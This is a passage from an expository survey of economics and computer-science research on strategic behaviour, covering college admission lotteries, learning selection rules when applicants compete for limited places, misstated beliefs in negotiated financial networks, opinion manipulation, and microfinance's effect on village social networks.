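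Krishna and colleagues propose giving the same score to all students whose results fall within a certain range and allocating the corresponding college seats among them at random. This can make every student better off, even the best student in the range, who gives up a better seat.

For example, suppose seats range evenly in value from 0 to 1, a student of ability x values a seat worth y at x·y, and abilities are bunched towards the top, with a share x² of students below ability x. In the ordinary contest, the best student wins the seat worth 1 but spends 2/3 on preparation to stay ahead of many close rivals, for a net gain of 1/3. If the college system allocates the seats by lottery, that student gets a seat worth 1/2 on average and spends nothing. Krishna and colleagues prove that pooling a range of results makes nobody worse off if and only if it benefits the best student in that range.

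They then estimated the distributions of ability and seats from Turkish admissions data. Among the policies on the frontier of improvements for all applicants, the one that helped the weakest applicants most pooled about the lowest 63% of scores and raised applicants' estimated utility by about 32%. In a laboratory experiment based on these estimates, people behaved broadly as the theory predicts, but some of those just above the pooled range made choices that slightly lowered their earnings, possibly because they liked the idea of a lottery.

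The 32% gain comes from a simulation in which preparation benefits students only by winning them a better seat. If some preparation also teaches them something useful, the gain from discouraging it would be smaller.

### Groups with unequal resources

If groups differ in their resources, competition no longer ranks applicants in order of skill. Liu and colleagues add a disadvantaged group whose members get a lower score for the same skill and effort. Suppose that score is 20% lower, the groups are equal in size and skill, and the other functions are as before. A strict cutoff then admits 28.9% of the advantaged group and 11.1% of the disadvantaged group. Even the most skilled disadvantaged applicant puts in effort worth 62% of the value of a place to get in, compared with 26% for an equally skilled advantaged applicant.

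Admitting half of the top 40% by lottery brings the two admission rates closer together, to 23.3% and 16.7%, and cuts the two costs to 10% and 4%. The school doesn't need to know who is disadvantaged, but it admits less skilled applicants. Liu and colleagues find that a pure lottery always gives the disadvantaged group its highest admission rate, while the effect of a partial lottery depends on how skill is distributed.

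Equally able groups can also diverge if they expect different rewards. In *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025), applicants make an effort only if a place is worth more to them than the effort needed to get it. Suppose one group's valuations of a place are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an equally large group's between 0 and 0.85, perhaps because its members expect lower pay afterwards. If there are places for 10% of applicants, 17.3% of the first group and 2.7% of the second get in. If the second group's valuations stop at 0.8, none of its members compete.

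The gap is smaller when there are more places. If there are places for half of all applicants and the second group's valuations go no higher than 0.8, that group's admission rate is 80% of the first's. The sharp drop to zero occurs partly because luck plays no role in admission. In Sahoo and Wager's model, by contrast, some people who make no effort still get in.

Retaking a test also gives applicants another chance at a lucky score. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) compares two ways American colleges combine repeated attempts. Single-sitting uses the attempt with the highest total, while superscoring adds up the best score in each section across attempts. If luck moves scores in each of two sections by a standard deviation of 30 points, a second attempt with no further study raises the total by an average of 24 points under single-sitting and 34 under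 superscoring.

Superscoring therefore gives a larger advantage to people who can afford to retake the test, and it gives students less reason to prepare for the first attempt. But single-sitting scoring favours students who have the resources to prepare for every section at once. Ling and colleagues find that neither rule is always better. In their model, students maximise their score minus its cost, whatever the cutoff, so the model covers how retaking distorts scores but not how a rising cutoff changes the decision to retake.

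### How much depends on the assumptions

Sahoo and Wager assume that applicants are myopic and consider only last year's cutoff. This makes no difference at an equilibrium, because the cutoff is the same every year and applicants who forecast it correctly would make the same choices. Away from equilibrium, it can matter a lot. In the example where the cutoff alternates between 0.49 and 0.71, the swings die out if applicants respond instead to the average of the last two cutoffs. Where there is no equilibrium, as with a standard deviation of 0.25, responding to such averages cannot make the cutoff settle.

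The assumption that everyone knows the formula matters even at equilibrium. Suppose that in the original example only half the applicants know how the college scores them, and the rest stay at their raw score. The informed half have a 33.1% chance of admission and the uninformed half 26.9%, almost the same gap as when half the applicants had tutors. Real applicants who don't know the formula may also waste effort on things it doesn't reward, as some people seem to have done in the Kenyan experiment.

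The proofs assume a finite number of applicant types, which looks less important. Sahoo and Wager made the assumption for technical convenience and conjecture that similar results hold without it. Celis and colleagues prove that a unique equilibrium exists in a model with a continuous range of types, no noise and a very large number of applicants, although their applicants anticipate one another's choices instead of following last year's cutoff. Variation among people may also partly substitute for noise, since people with different valuations or costs give up at different points.

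The college may also change its formula as applicants change. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) models an institution that tells rejected candidates how to improve, then recalculates its weights from the average profile of those it currently selects. When everyone follows the advice, the standard rises, which the paper links to the sociological idea of involution. In a simulation where candidates could improve their scores on the GRE, a graduate admissions test, but not their college grades, GRE scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off as candidates approached the maximum.

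Yang and Zhu conclude that the candidates selected first set both the standard and the direction in which others must compete, which can make early gaps persist. This conclusion follows largely from how the model sets the weights, since the institution bases them on the people it selects and never observes how those people perform. In the simulation, the spread of test scores eventually shrank, but a gap can still persist in traits that candidates cannot change, such as past grades.

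Applicants can affect one another even when places are unlimited. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) returns to the example of parents who buy books to impress an admissions office. Books become more expensive if every family does this, and the university may start to check if many applicants claim to be top of their class. The paper proves that a single equilibrium exists when these effects are symmetric between applicants and grow in a suitably regular way.

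This kind of interaction restrains manipulation. Suppose that manipulating by m lowers an applicant's payoff by m², and that each rival who manipulates by m′ lowers it by a further (m + m′)², a form Hossain and colleagues suggest for loan applications. With ten identical rivals, each applicant manipulates 1/21 as much as someone applying alone. In the college example, by contrast, increasing applicants and places in the same proportion leaves everyone's effort unchanged. A college could introduce some of this restraint by checking a claim more closely when many applicants make it.

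## Learning a selection rule when applicants compete

If applicants couldn't change their covariates, a college with a fixed number of places would need only a small extension of Manski's rule. It would estimate the CATE for each kind of applicant from a randomised trial, rank applicants by it and fill its places from the top. Debopam Bhattacharya and Pascaline Dupas (2012) used this approach to allocate subsidies for anti-malaria bed nets in Kenya. Their rule used covariates such as household size and wealth, which families were unlikely to change to get a subsidy.

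When applicants do respond to the scoring weights, changing the weights changes how they prepare. It also moves the cutoff, because the number of places is fixed. In *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, Sahoo and Wager show how to estimate both effects from an experiment and use them to improve the weights.

### Splitting the gradient

Write V(β, s, r) for the average outcome when the college uses weights β, applicants respond to a cutoff of s, and the college admits everyone who scores above r. In equilibrium, s and r both equal s(β), the cutoff that those weights produce. A small change in the weights then changes the average outcome at the rate

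∂V/∂β + (∂V/∂s + ∂V/∂r) · ds/dβ

Sahoo and Wager call ∂V/∂β the model gradient. It is the effect of changing the weights while holding the cutoff fixed, including any change in how applicants prepare. The rest of the effect is the equilibrium gradient, which comes from the resulting change in the cutoff. If places were unlimited, the cutoff would not have to move and only the model gradient would remain.

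The capacity constraint determines how far the cutoff moves. Let Π(β, s, r) be the share of applicants who score above r when they respond to s. In equilibrium this share must always equal the share of places, so its total derivative is zero:

∂Π/∂β + (∂Π/∂s − p) · ds/dβ = 0

Here p is the density of scores at the cutoff, or the rate at which applicants fall below the cutoff as it rises. Rearranging gives

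ds/dβ = (∂Π/∂β) / (p − ∂Π/∂s)

The numerator measures how many more applicants would score above a fixed cutoff under the new weights. The denominator measures how many applicants a higher cutoff removes, accounting for how it changes their preparation. *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (2025) differentiates capacity constraints in the same way to find how a small policy change moves the cutoffs of several schools at once.

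### What goes wrong if the cutoff is held fixed

In the earlier example, the college has places for 30% of applicants, costs are equal (g = 1) and the equilibrium cutoff is 0.698. Suppose that half the applicants have an art portfolio. The college has so far ignored portfolios, and nobody else can acquire one in time. If admitted, applicants with a portfolio stay enrolled for 6 months on average, and the others stay for 10. The college wants to maximise months of enrolment per applicant and is considering a bonus of 0.1 points for a portfolio.

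With the cutoff held fixed, the bonus raises the chance of admission for applicants with a portfolio from 30% to about 33.8%. A small part of this rise comes from these applicants making more effort, because effort is now more likely to get them in. Enrolment seems to rise by an average of 0.115 months per applicant. But the college would then admit 31.9% of applicants, and it has places for only 30%.

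The cutoff therefore has to rise by about 0.05, which lowers everyone's chance by 1.9 percentage points. Applicants with a portfolio end up with a 31.9% chance and the others with 28.1%. The college replaces some 10-month students with 6-month students, so average enrolment falls by 0.038 months per applicant.

A college that followed only the model gradient would keep raising the bonus, because it would count the benefit of admitting more students but ignore its limited capacity. If every admitted student were worth the same to the college, all sets of weights would be equally good, and the equilibrium gradient would exactly cancel the model gradient.

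### Running the experiment

The college doesn't know what effort costs its applicants, so it can't calculate these derivatives directly. Sahoo and Wager estimate them by giving each applicant a slightly different version of the rule. One round works as follows:

1. The college announces its weights and waits for the cutoff to settle.
2. For each applicant, it tosses a coin for each weight and moves that weight up or down by a small amount. Another coin toss moves the applicant's personal cutoff up or down. The college can do this by telling the applicant that it will deduct or add a small number of points.
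3. Applicants prepare for their own version of the rule.
4. The college scores them, including the personal adjustments, and sets a common cutoff that fills its places.
5. It runs four regressions on the random changes and estimates the density of scores at the cutoff.
6. It combines these estimates into a gradient, moves the weights a short way in that direction and starts again.

Each regression in effect compares applicants given an upward change with those given a downward change, then divides by the difference between their rules. The table shows the results a very large experiment with small changes would give in the portfolio example, starting from no bonus.

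| Quantity | How the college estimates it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ∂V/∂β | Regress outcomes on the changes in the weight | 1.15 |
| ∂V/∂s + ∂V/∂r | Regress outcomes on the changes in the cutoff | −3.06 |
| ∂Π/∂β | Regress scoring above the common cutoff on the changes in the weight | 0.191 |
| ∂Π/∂s | Regress scoring above the common cutoff on the changes in the cutoff | −0.035 |
| p | Divide the share of scores in a narrow band around the cutoff by the band's width | 0.348 |

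For the two regressions on scoring above the common cutoff, the college leaves out the points it added or deducted. This way, ∂Π/∂s captures only the change in preparation, which is slightly negative here because applicants facing a higher cutoff try a little less. The estimated gradient is

1.15 − 3.06 × 0.191 / (0.348 + 0.035) = −0.38

This is negative, so the college should not introduce the bonus.

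### Why small, balanced changes work

The experiment has to measure behaviour at the equilibrium without moving it. In the example, lowering everyone's cutoff by 0.1 would raise the share who clear it by about 3.8 percentage points. If the college instead lowers the cutoff by 0.1 for a random half and raises it by 0.1 for the rest, the two effects nearly cancel, and the share changes by less than 0.1 percentage points. Halving the cutoff changes reduces this remaining effect to about a quarter.

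Smaller changes are also harder to detect, so the method needs many applicants. With changes of 0.1 to both the weight and the cutoff, the estimated gradient in this example would have a standard error of about 0.7 with 1,000 applicants, nearly twice the slope the college is trying to measure. With 100,000 applicants it would be about 0.07.

The idea comes from *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019), which considers a platform deciding how much to pay freelance workers such as drivers. If the platform raises pay for a few randomly chosen drivers, more of them will work. If it raises pay for everyone, more drivers will share the same customers, so each will get fewer trips and the raise will attract fewer drivers than the trial suggested. The platform could avoid this error by changing everyone's pay from day to day, but then it might mistake the effect of rain for the effect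 of pay. Having more drivers would not help, because the rain affects them all.

Wager and Xu instead add a small amount to some workers' pay and subtract it from others' on the same day. They then use a model of how customers are shared among workers to convert individual responses into the whole market's response. In their simulation, pay starts at 30 and quickly settles near its best level of about 17. Comparing workers on the same day also avoids a weakness of Munro's sequential experiment, which has to compare whole rules across time.

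Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, extended the method to trials in markets with prices. They separate the direct effect of treatment, with prices held fixed, from the indirect effect, which occurs when treatment changes supply or demand and so changes prices for everyone. An ordinary randomised trial can estimate the direct effect. To estimate the indirect effect too, they add small random changes to the prices individuals face, for example through a platform's fees. In college admissions, the cutoff acts like a price because it rises until the number of successful applicants matches the number of places.

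### What the proof guarantees

Sahoo and Wager prove that their estimator is consistent, meaning that with high probability it gets arbitrarily close to the true gradient as the number of applicants grows. The proof requires that the random changes shrink at a suitable rate, that the cutoff has time to settle, and that the scores contain enough random noise to guarantee that the cutoff converges.

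Consistency does not give the college a margin of error for a particular number of applicants. The proof shows that a suitable sequence of ever smaller changes exists, but gives no formula for choosing it. The proof also assumes that preparation does not affect applicants' potential outcomes, so the result covers gaming but not improvement.

A consistent gradient estimate does not guarantee that the search will find the best weights either, because the search can stop at a local maximum. Sahoo and Wager test the full search only in simulations. For formal results, they refer to Wager and Xu, who study a platform that chooses a single payment.

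### A test built on survey data

The main simulation uses the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988, which followed a representative sample of American eighth graders through school and afterward. It includes 14,915 students, with four test scores and five average grades for each. The survey records students' results but not what they would have scored without special effort, so Sahoo and Wager had to make assumptions about how hard the results were to change.

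They assumed that test scores were easy to change, and equally so for everyone. Grades were harder to change, with difficulty inversely proportional to the student's percentile for socioeconomic status, so raising a grade was half as hard for a student at the 80th percentile as for one at the 40th. They also assumed that the recorded results were best responses to a rule that weighted all nine covariates equally, and they subtracted the implied effort to get each student's raw scores. They then grouped the students into eight types to keep the computation manageable.

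The simulated college had places for 30% of applicants. Separate simulations used three objectives, which were months of enrolment after school, raw test performance, and admitting students of low socioeconomic status. Rejected students counted as zero. Sahoo and Wager compared three methods. The capacity-only method estimates the CATE from a randomised trial and admits the applicants with the highest estimates until the places are full. The strategy-only method follows the model gradient, and the combined method follows the full gradient. The table shows the average value per applicant at equilibrium over 10 trials, with the reported variation.

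| Objective | Capacity-only | Strategy-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months enrolled | 4.02 ± 0.06 | 5.10 ± 0.14 | 5.95 ± 0.21 |
| Raw test performance | 2.68 ± 0.21 | 2.65 ± 0.01 | 2.77 ± 0.01 |
| Low socioeconomic status | 1.63 ± 0.02 | 1.71 ± 0.01 | 2.71 ± 0.01 |

The combined method did best on all three objectives. It beat the strategy-only method by 17% on months enrolled, 5% on test performance and 58% on low socioeconomic status. All three differences were highly statistically significant, which rules out chance in the simulation but doesn't show that real students behave like the simulated ones.

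The model and equilibrium gradients largely cancelled each other in these simulations, as they do in the portfolio example. The weights from a single trial show the effect of leaving out one of these gradients. When the objective was to admit students of low status, the strategy-only method gave positive weight to every test and grade, even though the outcome was strongly associated with low status and richer students could raise their grades more easily. A likely reason is that every admitted student adds to the objective, so lifting more scores over a fixed cutoff appears to improve it. The combined method gave the tests almost no weight and all five grades negative weight.

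Two smaller simulations illustrate when each part of the method matters. In one, half the applicants are "naturals" with high raw scores, and half are "gamers" with lower raw scores who can easily inflate one of two covariates. The capacity-only method relies on the covariate that gamers can inflate, and only 35% of those above the cutoff are naturals. The best rule relies mostly on the other covariate and raises that share to 69%. In the other simulation, which has ten covariates, the capacity-only method scores 5.83, the strategy-only method 6.12 and the combined method 6.15, so most of the gain comes from allowing for strategic behaviour rather than for the moving cutoff.

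### How the objective decides who gets in

The college admitted different social groups under the three objectives. Months of enrolment had a correlation of 0.44 with socioeconomic status, and the best-performing rule for this objective favoured richer students. It put a lot of weight on some grades that these students could raise more easily. Raw test performance had a correlation of only 0.07 with status, and the college admitted students from a range of backgrounds. The objective based on low status had a correlation of −0.82 with status, and the college mostly admitted poorer students.

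A college could therefore favour richer students without using their family background, by choosing an outcome correlated with it. Months of enrolment also suit the college's purpose less well than they seem to. The survey records how long students attended any institution, but the simulation assumes that a rejected student would have attended none, when many go elsewhere. If richer students would have stayed in education anyway, a place at this college adds less to their enrolment than the simulation assumes, and the best rule might favour them less.

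The rule for admitting poorer students rewards low grades, but the simulation assumes that lowering a grade takes as much effort as raising it by the same amount. Real students could do badly on purpose with very little effort, so the rule would be much easier to game than it is in the simulation.

### Obstacles to using it on real applicants

The method does not require knowledge of applicants' costs, because it measures how they respond. The survey test, however, assumes these costs, and its students behave according to the model used in the proofs. The noise representing luck has a variance of 1.44, which is above the 1.21 needed for a unique equilibrium but below the 2.42 that the consistency proof requires to guarantee that the cutoff converges. The search can still work without that guarantee, and apparently did here.

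Scale is a bigger practical obstacle. Each search took 50 steps and used a million simulated students per step. A college that took one step per admissions round would need 50 years, even if it had a million applicants each time. It would also learn the results of each step more than two years after students left school, because the enrolment measure covers June 1992 to August 1994. A platform that makes millions of quick decisions could use the method more easily.

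The experiment may also face the same legal limits as a lottery, because one of two applicants with identical results might get in while the other did not. The changes affect only people near the cutoff, but the decision matters most for them.

Applicants must also believe what the college tells them about their own version of the rule. If they compare their versions and prepare for the average rule instead, the regressions will capture how the random changes affect scores but miss how they affect preparation. The same would happen if applicants ignored very small changes. The survey simulation changed each weight by 0.025, whereas nine equal weights would be 0.33 each. Few people would revise their study plans over such a small difference. Björkegren and colleagues gave people in Nairobi different formulas in the same week, but those people had agreed to take part and could see how the formula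 affected their payments.

### Methods that need fewer assumptions

Chen, Chen and Li (2024), in *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, model how applicants respond to a selection rule without specifying a utility or cost function. They separate the few covariates that applicants can change, such as a language test score, from the many that are fixed. They assume that applicants choose among a few options, such as a low, medium or high test score, by comparing the chance of admission under each. They use data from past rounds to fit a statistical model of which option applicants choose given these chances. A college can then use the model to predict how a new rule would change applicants' choices.

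This approach uses every applicant's choice in a round, so it should need fewer rounds than a method that records only the average result. Chen and colleagues also allow effort to change outcomes, which Sahoo and Wager's proof rules out. However, each applicant's chance of treatment depends only on their own covariates, so the set-up excludes competition for places. The menu of treatment chances would be harder to describe to applicants if those chances depended on a cutoff that was still changing.

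Munro (2025), in *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets*, studies incentive-compatible allocation systems with known rules, including some used for school choice. Applicants still compete in these systems, but they have no reason to misreport their preferences, so an intervention can change what they report only by changing what they want. The researcher can reweight the data to represent a market in which everyone received the intervention, then rerun the allocation to find the new cutoffs. This method needs data from only one market and doesn't require random changes to anyone's cutoff. It assumes that one family's treatment doesn't affect what another family reports, and that treatment is as good as random given families' observed characteristics.

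Munro applied the method to Chilean families who said they had received government information about school quality. If one ignores competition, giving the information to every family appears to raise low-income families' access to good schools by nearly 1.5 percentage points. But good schools have limited places, so they become harder to get into as more families apply. Accounting for this reduces the estimated gain to 0.5 points. Giving the information only to selected families would raise access by an estimated 1.8 points.

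## Misstated beliefs and the networks they produce

So far, someone in charge has announced a rule and others have responded to it. When two firms negotiate a contract, nobody is in charge. Each firm states how much the deal is worth to it, and the contract's size and price depend on both statements. A firm that deals with several others must also consider how its statement to one affects its contracts with the rest. *Strategic Negotiations in Endogenous Network Formation* (Jalan and Chakrabarti, 2024) models what happens when any number of the parties misstate their beliefs.

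### The network that honest agents would form

The starting point is the model in *Incentive-Aware Models of Financial Networks* (Jalan, Chakrabarti and Sarkar, 2022), in which everyone is honest. The network consists of contracts between agents, which may be firms, countries or individuals. Each agent has a belief about the return on a unit of each contract. The two parties to a contract can hold different beliefs. For example, a borrower values a loan by what it will pay for, while a lender values it by the chance of repayment.

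Agents like high returns and dislike risk. If w is the list of agent i's contract sizes, μ the returns it expects per unit and p the payments it makes per unit, its utility is

w·(μ − p) − γ · wᵀΣw

The matrix Σ holds the variances and covariances of the returns, and γ measures how much the agent dislikes risk. Covariances matter because one contract can offset the risk of another. For example, a firm may buy fire insurance even though it expects to lose money on it, because the policy pays out when a fire has damaged the rest of its business.

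Both parties must agree on the size of a contract, and the payments make this possible. A borrower who wants a larger loan than the lender would like to give can offer extra interest. The network is stable when no agent, at the agreed payments, wants a contract of a different size. For each agent this requires

μ − p = 2γΣw

What one party pays, the other receives, so the payments cancel when these conditions are added across the two sides of each contract. Let M be the matrix whose columns are the agents' beliefs, W the matrix of contract sizes and Γ the diagonal matrix of the agents' γ values. Then

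M + Mᵀ = 2(ΣWΓ + ΓWΣ)

This equation has exactly one solution for W. Jalan and colleagues show that agents can reach it through repeated negotiations in pairs, and that no cartel can profit by breaking away from it. The solution also gives the contract sizes that maximize total utility, since payments only move utility from one agent to another. Any misstatement that changes the contracts therefore lowers total utility, even if it helps the agent who makes it.

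### Choosing what to claim

Jalan and Chakrabarti add a stage before the contracts form:

1. Each strategic agent privately chooses a negotiating position, which is the list of returns it will claim to expect. Honest agents state their true beliefs.
2. All the agents reveal their positions at once, and nobody can revise them.
3. Contracts and payments form as if every position were true.
4. Each agent's utility depends on these contracts and payments and on its true beliefs.

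Strategic agents can misstate expected returns but not their dislike of risk or the covariances. In the basic version they know everyone's true beliefs, though an extension gives them only a probability distribution over those beliefs.

Jalan and Chakrabarti prove that no agent, even one facing a rival, wants to make ever more extreme claims, because an agent's utility is always a downward-curving quadratic function of its own position. An extreme claim produces a very large contract, in one direction or the other, and the contract's risk grows with the square of its size while its return grows only in proportion to its size.

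The best response is also linear in the other agents' positions. An agent who is unsure what the others will claim therefore needs to know only the average of each possible claim, and gains nothing by randomising its own. In an equilibrium, every strategic agent satisfies its own set of linear equations. With n agents, s of them strategic, finding the equilibria means solving all n × s equations together. If they have no solution, which can happen, no equilibrium exists, and the paper's algorithm detects this.

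### One investor and two funds

In the paper's main example, an investor trades with two hedge funds. The investor truly expects a return of 5 per unit from each contract, and each fund expects 1. The funds do not want to trade with each other. Suppose the funds' returns are uncorrelated, every variance is 1 and every agent has γ = 1. Each contract can then be worked out separately.

If the investor states x and a fund states y, the stability conditions give

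contract size = (x + y)/4

payment per unit from investor to fund = (x − y)/2

A fund that claims to expect less gets a higher payment on a smaller contract. Its true utility is its return plus the payment, minus the risk:

(x + y)/4 · [1 + (x − y)/2] − [(x + y)/4]² = (x + y)(4 + x − 3y)/16

If the investor is honest, x is 5. A fund that states 1 gets 2.25. A fund that states −5 gets no contract at all, and one that states 3 gets a contract so large and so poorly paid that its utility is also zero. The best claim lies halfway between these two, at −1. For any x, the fund's best response is

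y = (2 − x)/3

The investor's utility from each contract is (x + y)(20 − 3x + y)/16, and the best response is

x = (10 − y)/3

When everyone is strategic, both equations must hold. Substituting one into the other gives x = 3.5 and y = −0.5. The table compares the possible cases.

| Who is strategic | Investor states | Each fund states | Size of each contract | Payment per unit | Investor's utility | Each fund's utility | Total |
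|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 9 |
| Both funds | 5 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| The investor | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Everyone | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 3.375 | 1.6875 | 6.75 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. If only one misstates its beliefs, it gains at the other's expense. If both do, the payment returns to 2, the same as when both are honest, but the contracts are half as large and everyone is worse off.

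The formula that Jalan and Chakrabarti print for the last case gives different positions, 2.6 for the investor and −0.2 for each fund. These are not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because an investor facing funds that state −0.2 would do better by stating 3.4. The printed formula lets the funds react to the investor's claim, so it describes a game in which the investor makes its claim first. The paper's theorem for two agents matches the table.

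The assumption that nobody can renegotiate matters a great deal. When everyone is strategic, the investor and the funds agree on a payment of 2 per unit, and at that payment they would all actually prefer contracts of 1.5 instead of 0.75. If they could renegotiate after setting the payment, they could double the contracts and recover the whole loss. But agents who expected this would choose different positions from the start, so the model does not determine how much loss would remain.

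In a second example from Jalan and Chakrabarti, two agents can invest in themselves as well as trade, and an agent sometimes gains by claiming a higher return from the contract than it expects. In their formula, this happens exactly when the honest contract would be negative, meaning that the agents trade in the reverse direction, for instance to hedge their own investments. Claiming a high return on the ordinary contract then makes an agent seem less keen on the reversed one. Strategic agents in this example always understate their interest in the deal they are about to make. They report the returns on their own investments honestly, even though overstating them might seem an obvious bargaining tactic.

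### Funds that hedge each other

The outcome changes if one fund tends to do well when the other does badly. Let ρ be the correlation between them, and suppose that each fund can misstate only its return from trading with the investor. As ρ approaches −1, an investor who holds equal amounts of both funds bears almost no risk. An honest investor then pays nearly the full return of 5 per unit. If the funds are honest too, each contract has a size of 3, each fund's utility is 9 and the investor's is close to zero.

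The funds can't raise their average payment above this, but each can raise its own at the other's expense. If one fund lowers its stated return from 1 to −1, its payment rises from 5 to 5.67 and its rival's falls to 4.33. The next table shows a fund's utility for each pair of claims when ρ is close to −1.

| | Rival states 1 | Rival states −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund states 1 | 9.00 | 7.11 |
| Fund states −1 | 10.11 | 8.00 |

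Each fund does better by stating −1 whatever its rival does. When both state −1, the changes in payment cancel, the contracts shrink from 3 to 2, and each fund ends up with 8 instead of 9. With uncorrelated funds, both gained from misstating their beliefs to an honest investor. This gain turns into a loss at a correlation of about −0.71.

The funds lose because they trade too little. By Jalan and Chakrabarti's formulas, the contracts get smaller, and at a payment of 5 each fund would prefer to go back to a contract of 3. Jalan and Chakrabarti write instead that the funds compete for the investor and end up with more risk than they would like, but their formulas don't support this.

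If the investor is also strategic, the simultaneous equilibrium near ρ = −1 gives the investor a utility of 5.76 and each fund 2.88. Compared with universal honesty, the investor gains a great deal and the funds lose more than two thirds of their utility. The paper reaches the same qualitative conclusion using its printed formula. With the corrected positions, the investor prefers universal misstatement to universal honesty only when the correlation is below about −0.51.

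### Trade among 46 economies

Jalan and Chakrabarti simulated strategic negotiations among 46 large economies to see whether such patterns appear in a larger network. They took the total trade between each pair of countries in each quarter from OECD statistics, treated these amounts as the contracts of an honest stable network, and inferred beliefs that would produce them. They then calculated how the network would change if only the United Kingdom negotiated strategically, and if every country did. In the second case, the algorithm has to solve 2,116 (46 × 46) equations.

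The United Kingdom did best when it was the only strategic country. In most quarters it also did better when every country was strategic than when every country was honest, but in the last quarter shown it did worse. The Netherlands did best when all the others were honest. Simulations with the United States or India as the only strategic country gave similar results.

The honest network maximises total utility in this model, so in most quarters the United Kingdom's gain must have been smaller than the other countries' combined loss. Countries in a large network can therefore disagree about whether universal honesty would be better, unlike the agents in the example with uncorrelated funds.

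The simulation is weak evidence of how countries negotiate in practice. It uses observed trade as the honest benchmark, although Jalan and Chakrabarti acknowledge that real trade already reflects bargaining. They describe the simulation as adding their algorithm to whatever strategies countries already use. The utilities also come from the fitted model, so they don't measure national income or welfare. The simulation does show that the effect on one country depends heavily on which others are strategic, even when the network and contract sizes come from real data.

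### Opinions stated for effect

People can also misstate their opinions to influence a group, without any contract or payment. For example, if a city council averages public comments on a building plan, residents who know this have a reason to exaggerate. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies this problem when a platform combines opinions from several channels, such as a website and a public meeting.

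In their model each person wants the final consensus to be close to their own opinion but pays a cost for stating something else. With one channel, a person with opinion θ and influence π over the consensus chooses a report x to minimise

½(consensus − θ)² + ½c(x − θ)²

where c measures how costly it is to misreport. There is a unique equilibrium, and in it everyone reports an opinion further from the consensus than the one they hold:

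x = consensus + (1 + π/c)(θ − consensus)

Suppose two people have equal influence and hold opinions of 0 and 10. If c is 1 for both, they report −2.5 and 12.5. The consensus is still 5 because the exaggerations cancel, but the reports are 15 apart and the opinions only 10, so measuring polarisation from the reports would overestimate it by half. If c is instead 0.25 for the second person, which makes misreporting easier for them, the reports become −3.3 and 16.7 and the consensus moves to 6.7.

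Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the consensus is wrong only when the people who can manipulate it most, relative to their influence, also tend to hold opinions on one side. They also find that adding a channel with a small weight always reduces any existing distortion if the channel leaves everyone's overall influence the same, even if lying on it carries very little penalty. A person's power to manipulate through a channel depends on the square of their influence there, so dividing their influence among channels reduces that power.

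Too much weight on a cheap channel increases distortion. In a six-person example, the distortion with one channel is 0.174. It falls to 0.143 when a second channel gets 22% of the weight, returns to 0.174 at about 44%, and reaches 0.441 when the second channel gets all the weight. A new channel can also do harm at a small weight if it gives more influence to people with extreme opinions.

*Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries* (Jalan and Papachristou, 2025) uses a standard model in which people's public opinions settle at a compromise between their own views and their neighbours'. Before this process starts, some people choose a false view to feed into it. The model penalises them for how far their eventual public opinion is from their true view and from their neighbours' opinions, but not for lying itself.

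Suppose two neighbours truly hold views of 0 and 3 and give equal weight to both concerns. If they are honest, their public opinions settle at 1 and 2. If both are strategic, they act as though their views were −0.75 and 3.75, and their public opinions settle at 0.75 and 2.25. Each tries to pull the other closer, but the gap grows from 1 to 1.5, and by their own measure both are about 41% worse off. As in the contract model, the equilibrium comes from a set of linear equations, and people can all lose by misstating their beliefs.

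Jalan and Papachristou then ran simulations on networks of 548 Twitter users, 556 Reddit users and 1,490 political blogs. When only the most central 1% of people acted strategically, polarisation and disagreement could rise by several orders of magnitude. Adding more strategic people sometimes reduced disagreement because they pulled in opposite directions. The networks are real, and the Twitter and Reddit opinions come from analysing what users wrote, but the strategic behaviour is simulated. The very large effects may partly reflect the model's lack of any direct penalty for lying, even for enormous lies.

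The two models also assume that people can report any number, but most public opinion comes in coarser forms, such as votes, star ratings and endorsements. *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) derives these coarse forms from people's strategic incentives instead of assuming them.

### When a programme changes who deals with whom

A policy can also change a network without anyone misstating a belief. In many poor villages, households borrow from friends and relatives when they are short of money. If a bank arrives, some of these relationships become less useful and people may let them lapse, which changes the network through which the bank's effects spread.

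*Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit Markets* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2024) studies how microfinance affected social networks in two parts of India. In Karnataka, a microfinance lender planned to enter 75 villages but had reached only 43 when a series of crises stopped its expansion. The researchers mapped relationships between households before the lender arrived and again afterwards. In the villages it entered, the probability of a link between any two households fell by 11% relative to the villages it did not reach.

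The lender had not chosen the 43 villages at random, so they might have changed differently anyway. In the city of Hyderabad, however, another lender entered a randomly chosen half of 104 neighbourhoods first and the rest two years later. Six years after the first entry, households in the early neighbourhoods had 22% fewer links than those in the later ones. Both groups had had access to microfinance by then, so this figure compares longer with shorter exposure. Neither the village estimate nor the Hyderabad one is very precise, with p-values of 0.077 and 0.062, but both show fewer links.

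More surprisingly, households that were unlikely to borrow lost at least as many links with one another as borrowers did. In Karnataka, an existing link between two such households was 5.8 percentage points less likely to survive if the lender came to the village. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people maintain friendships by spending time in shared places, such as tea shops. If likely borrowers go there less because they no longer need informal loans, others have less reason to go, and they lose touch with one another too. The researchers developed this explanation after seeing the Karnataka results but before analysing the Hyderabad network data, which makes the agreement between the two more convincing.

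These losses affect how one should measure the benefits of microfinance. In Hyderabad, households unlikely to borrow became less able to keep up their spending when their income fell. An analyst who compared borrowers with non-borrowers in the same neighbourhood would count this harm to non-borrowers as a benefit to borrowers. Comparing whole neighbourhoods avoids the error, as long as few relationships cross between them.

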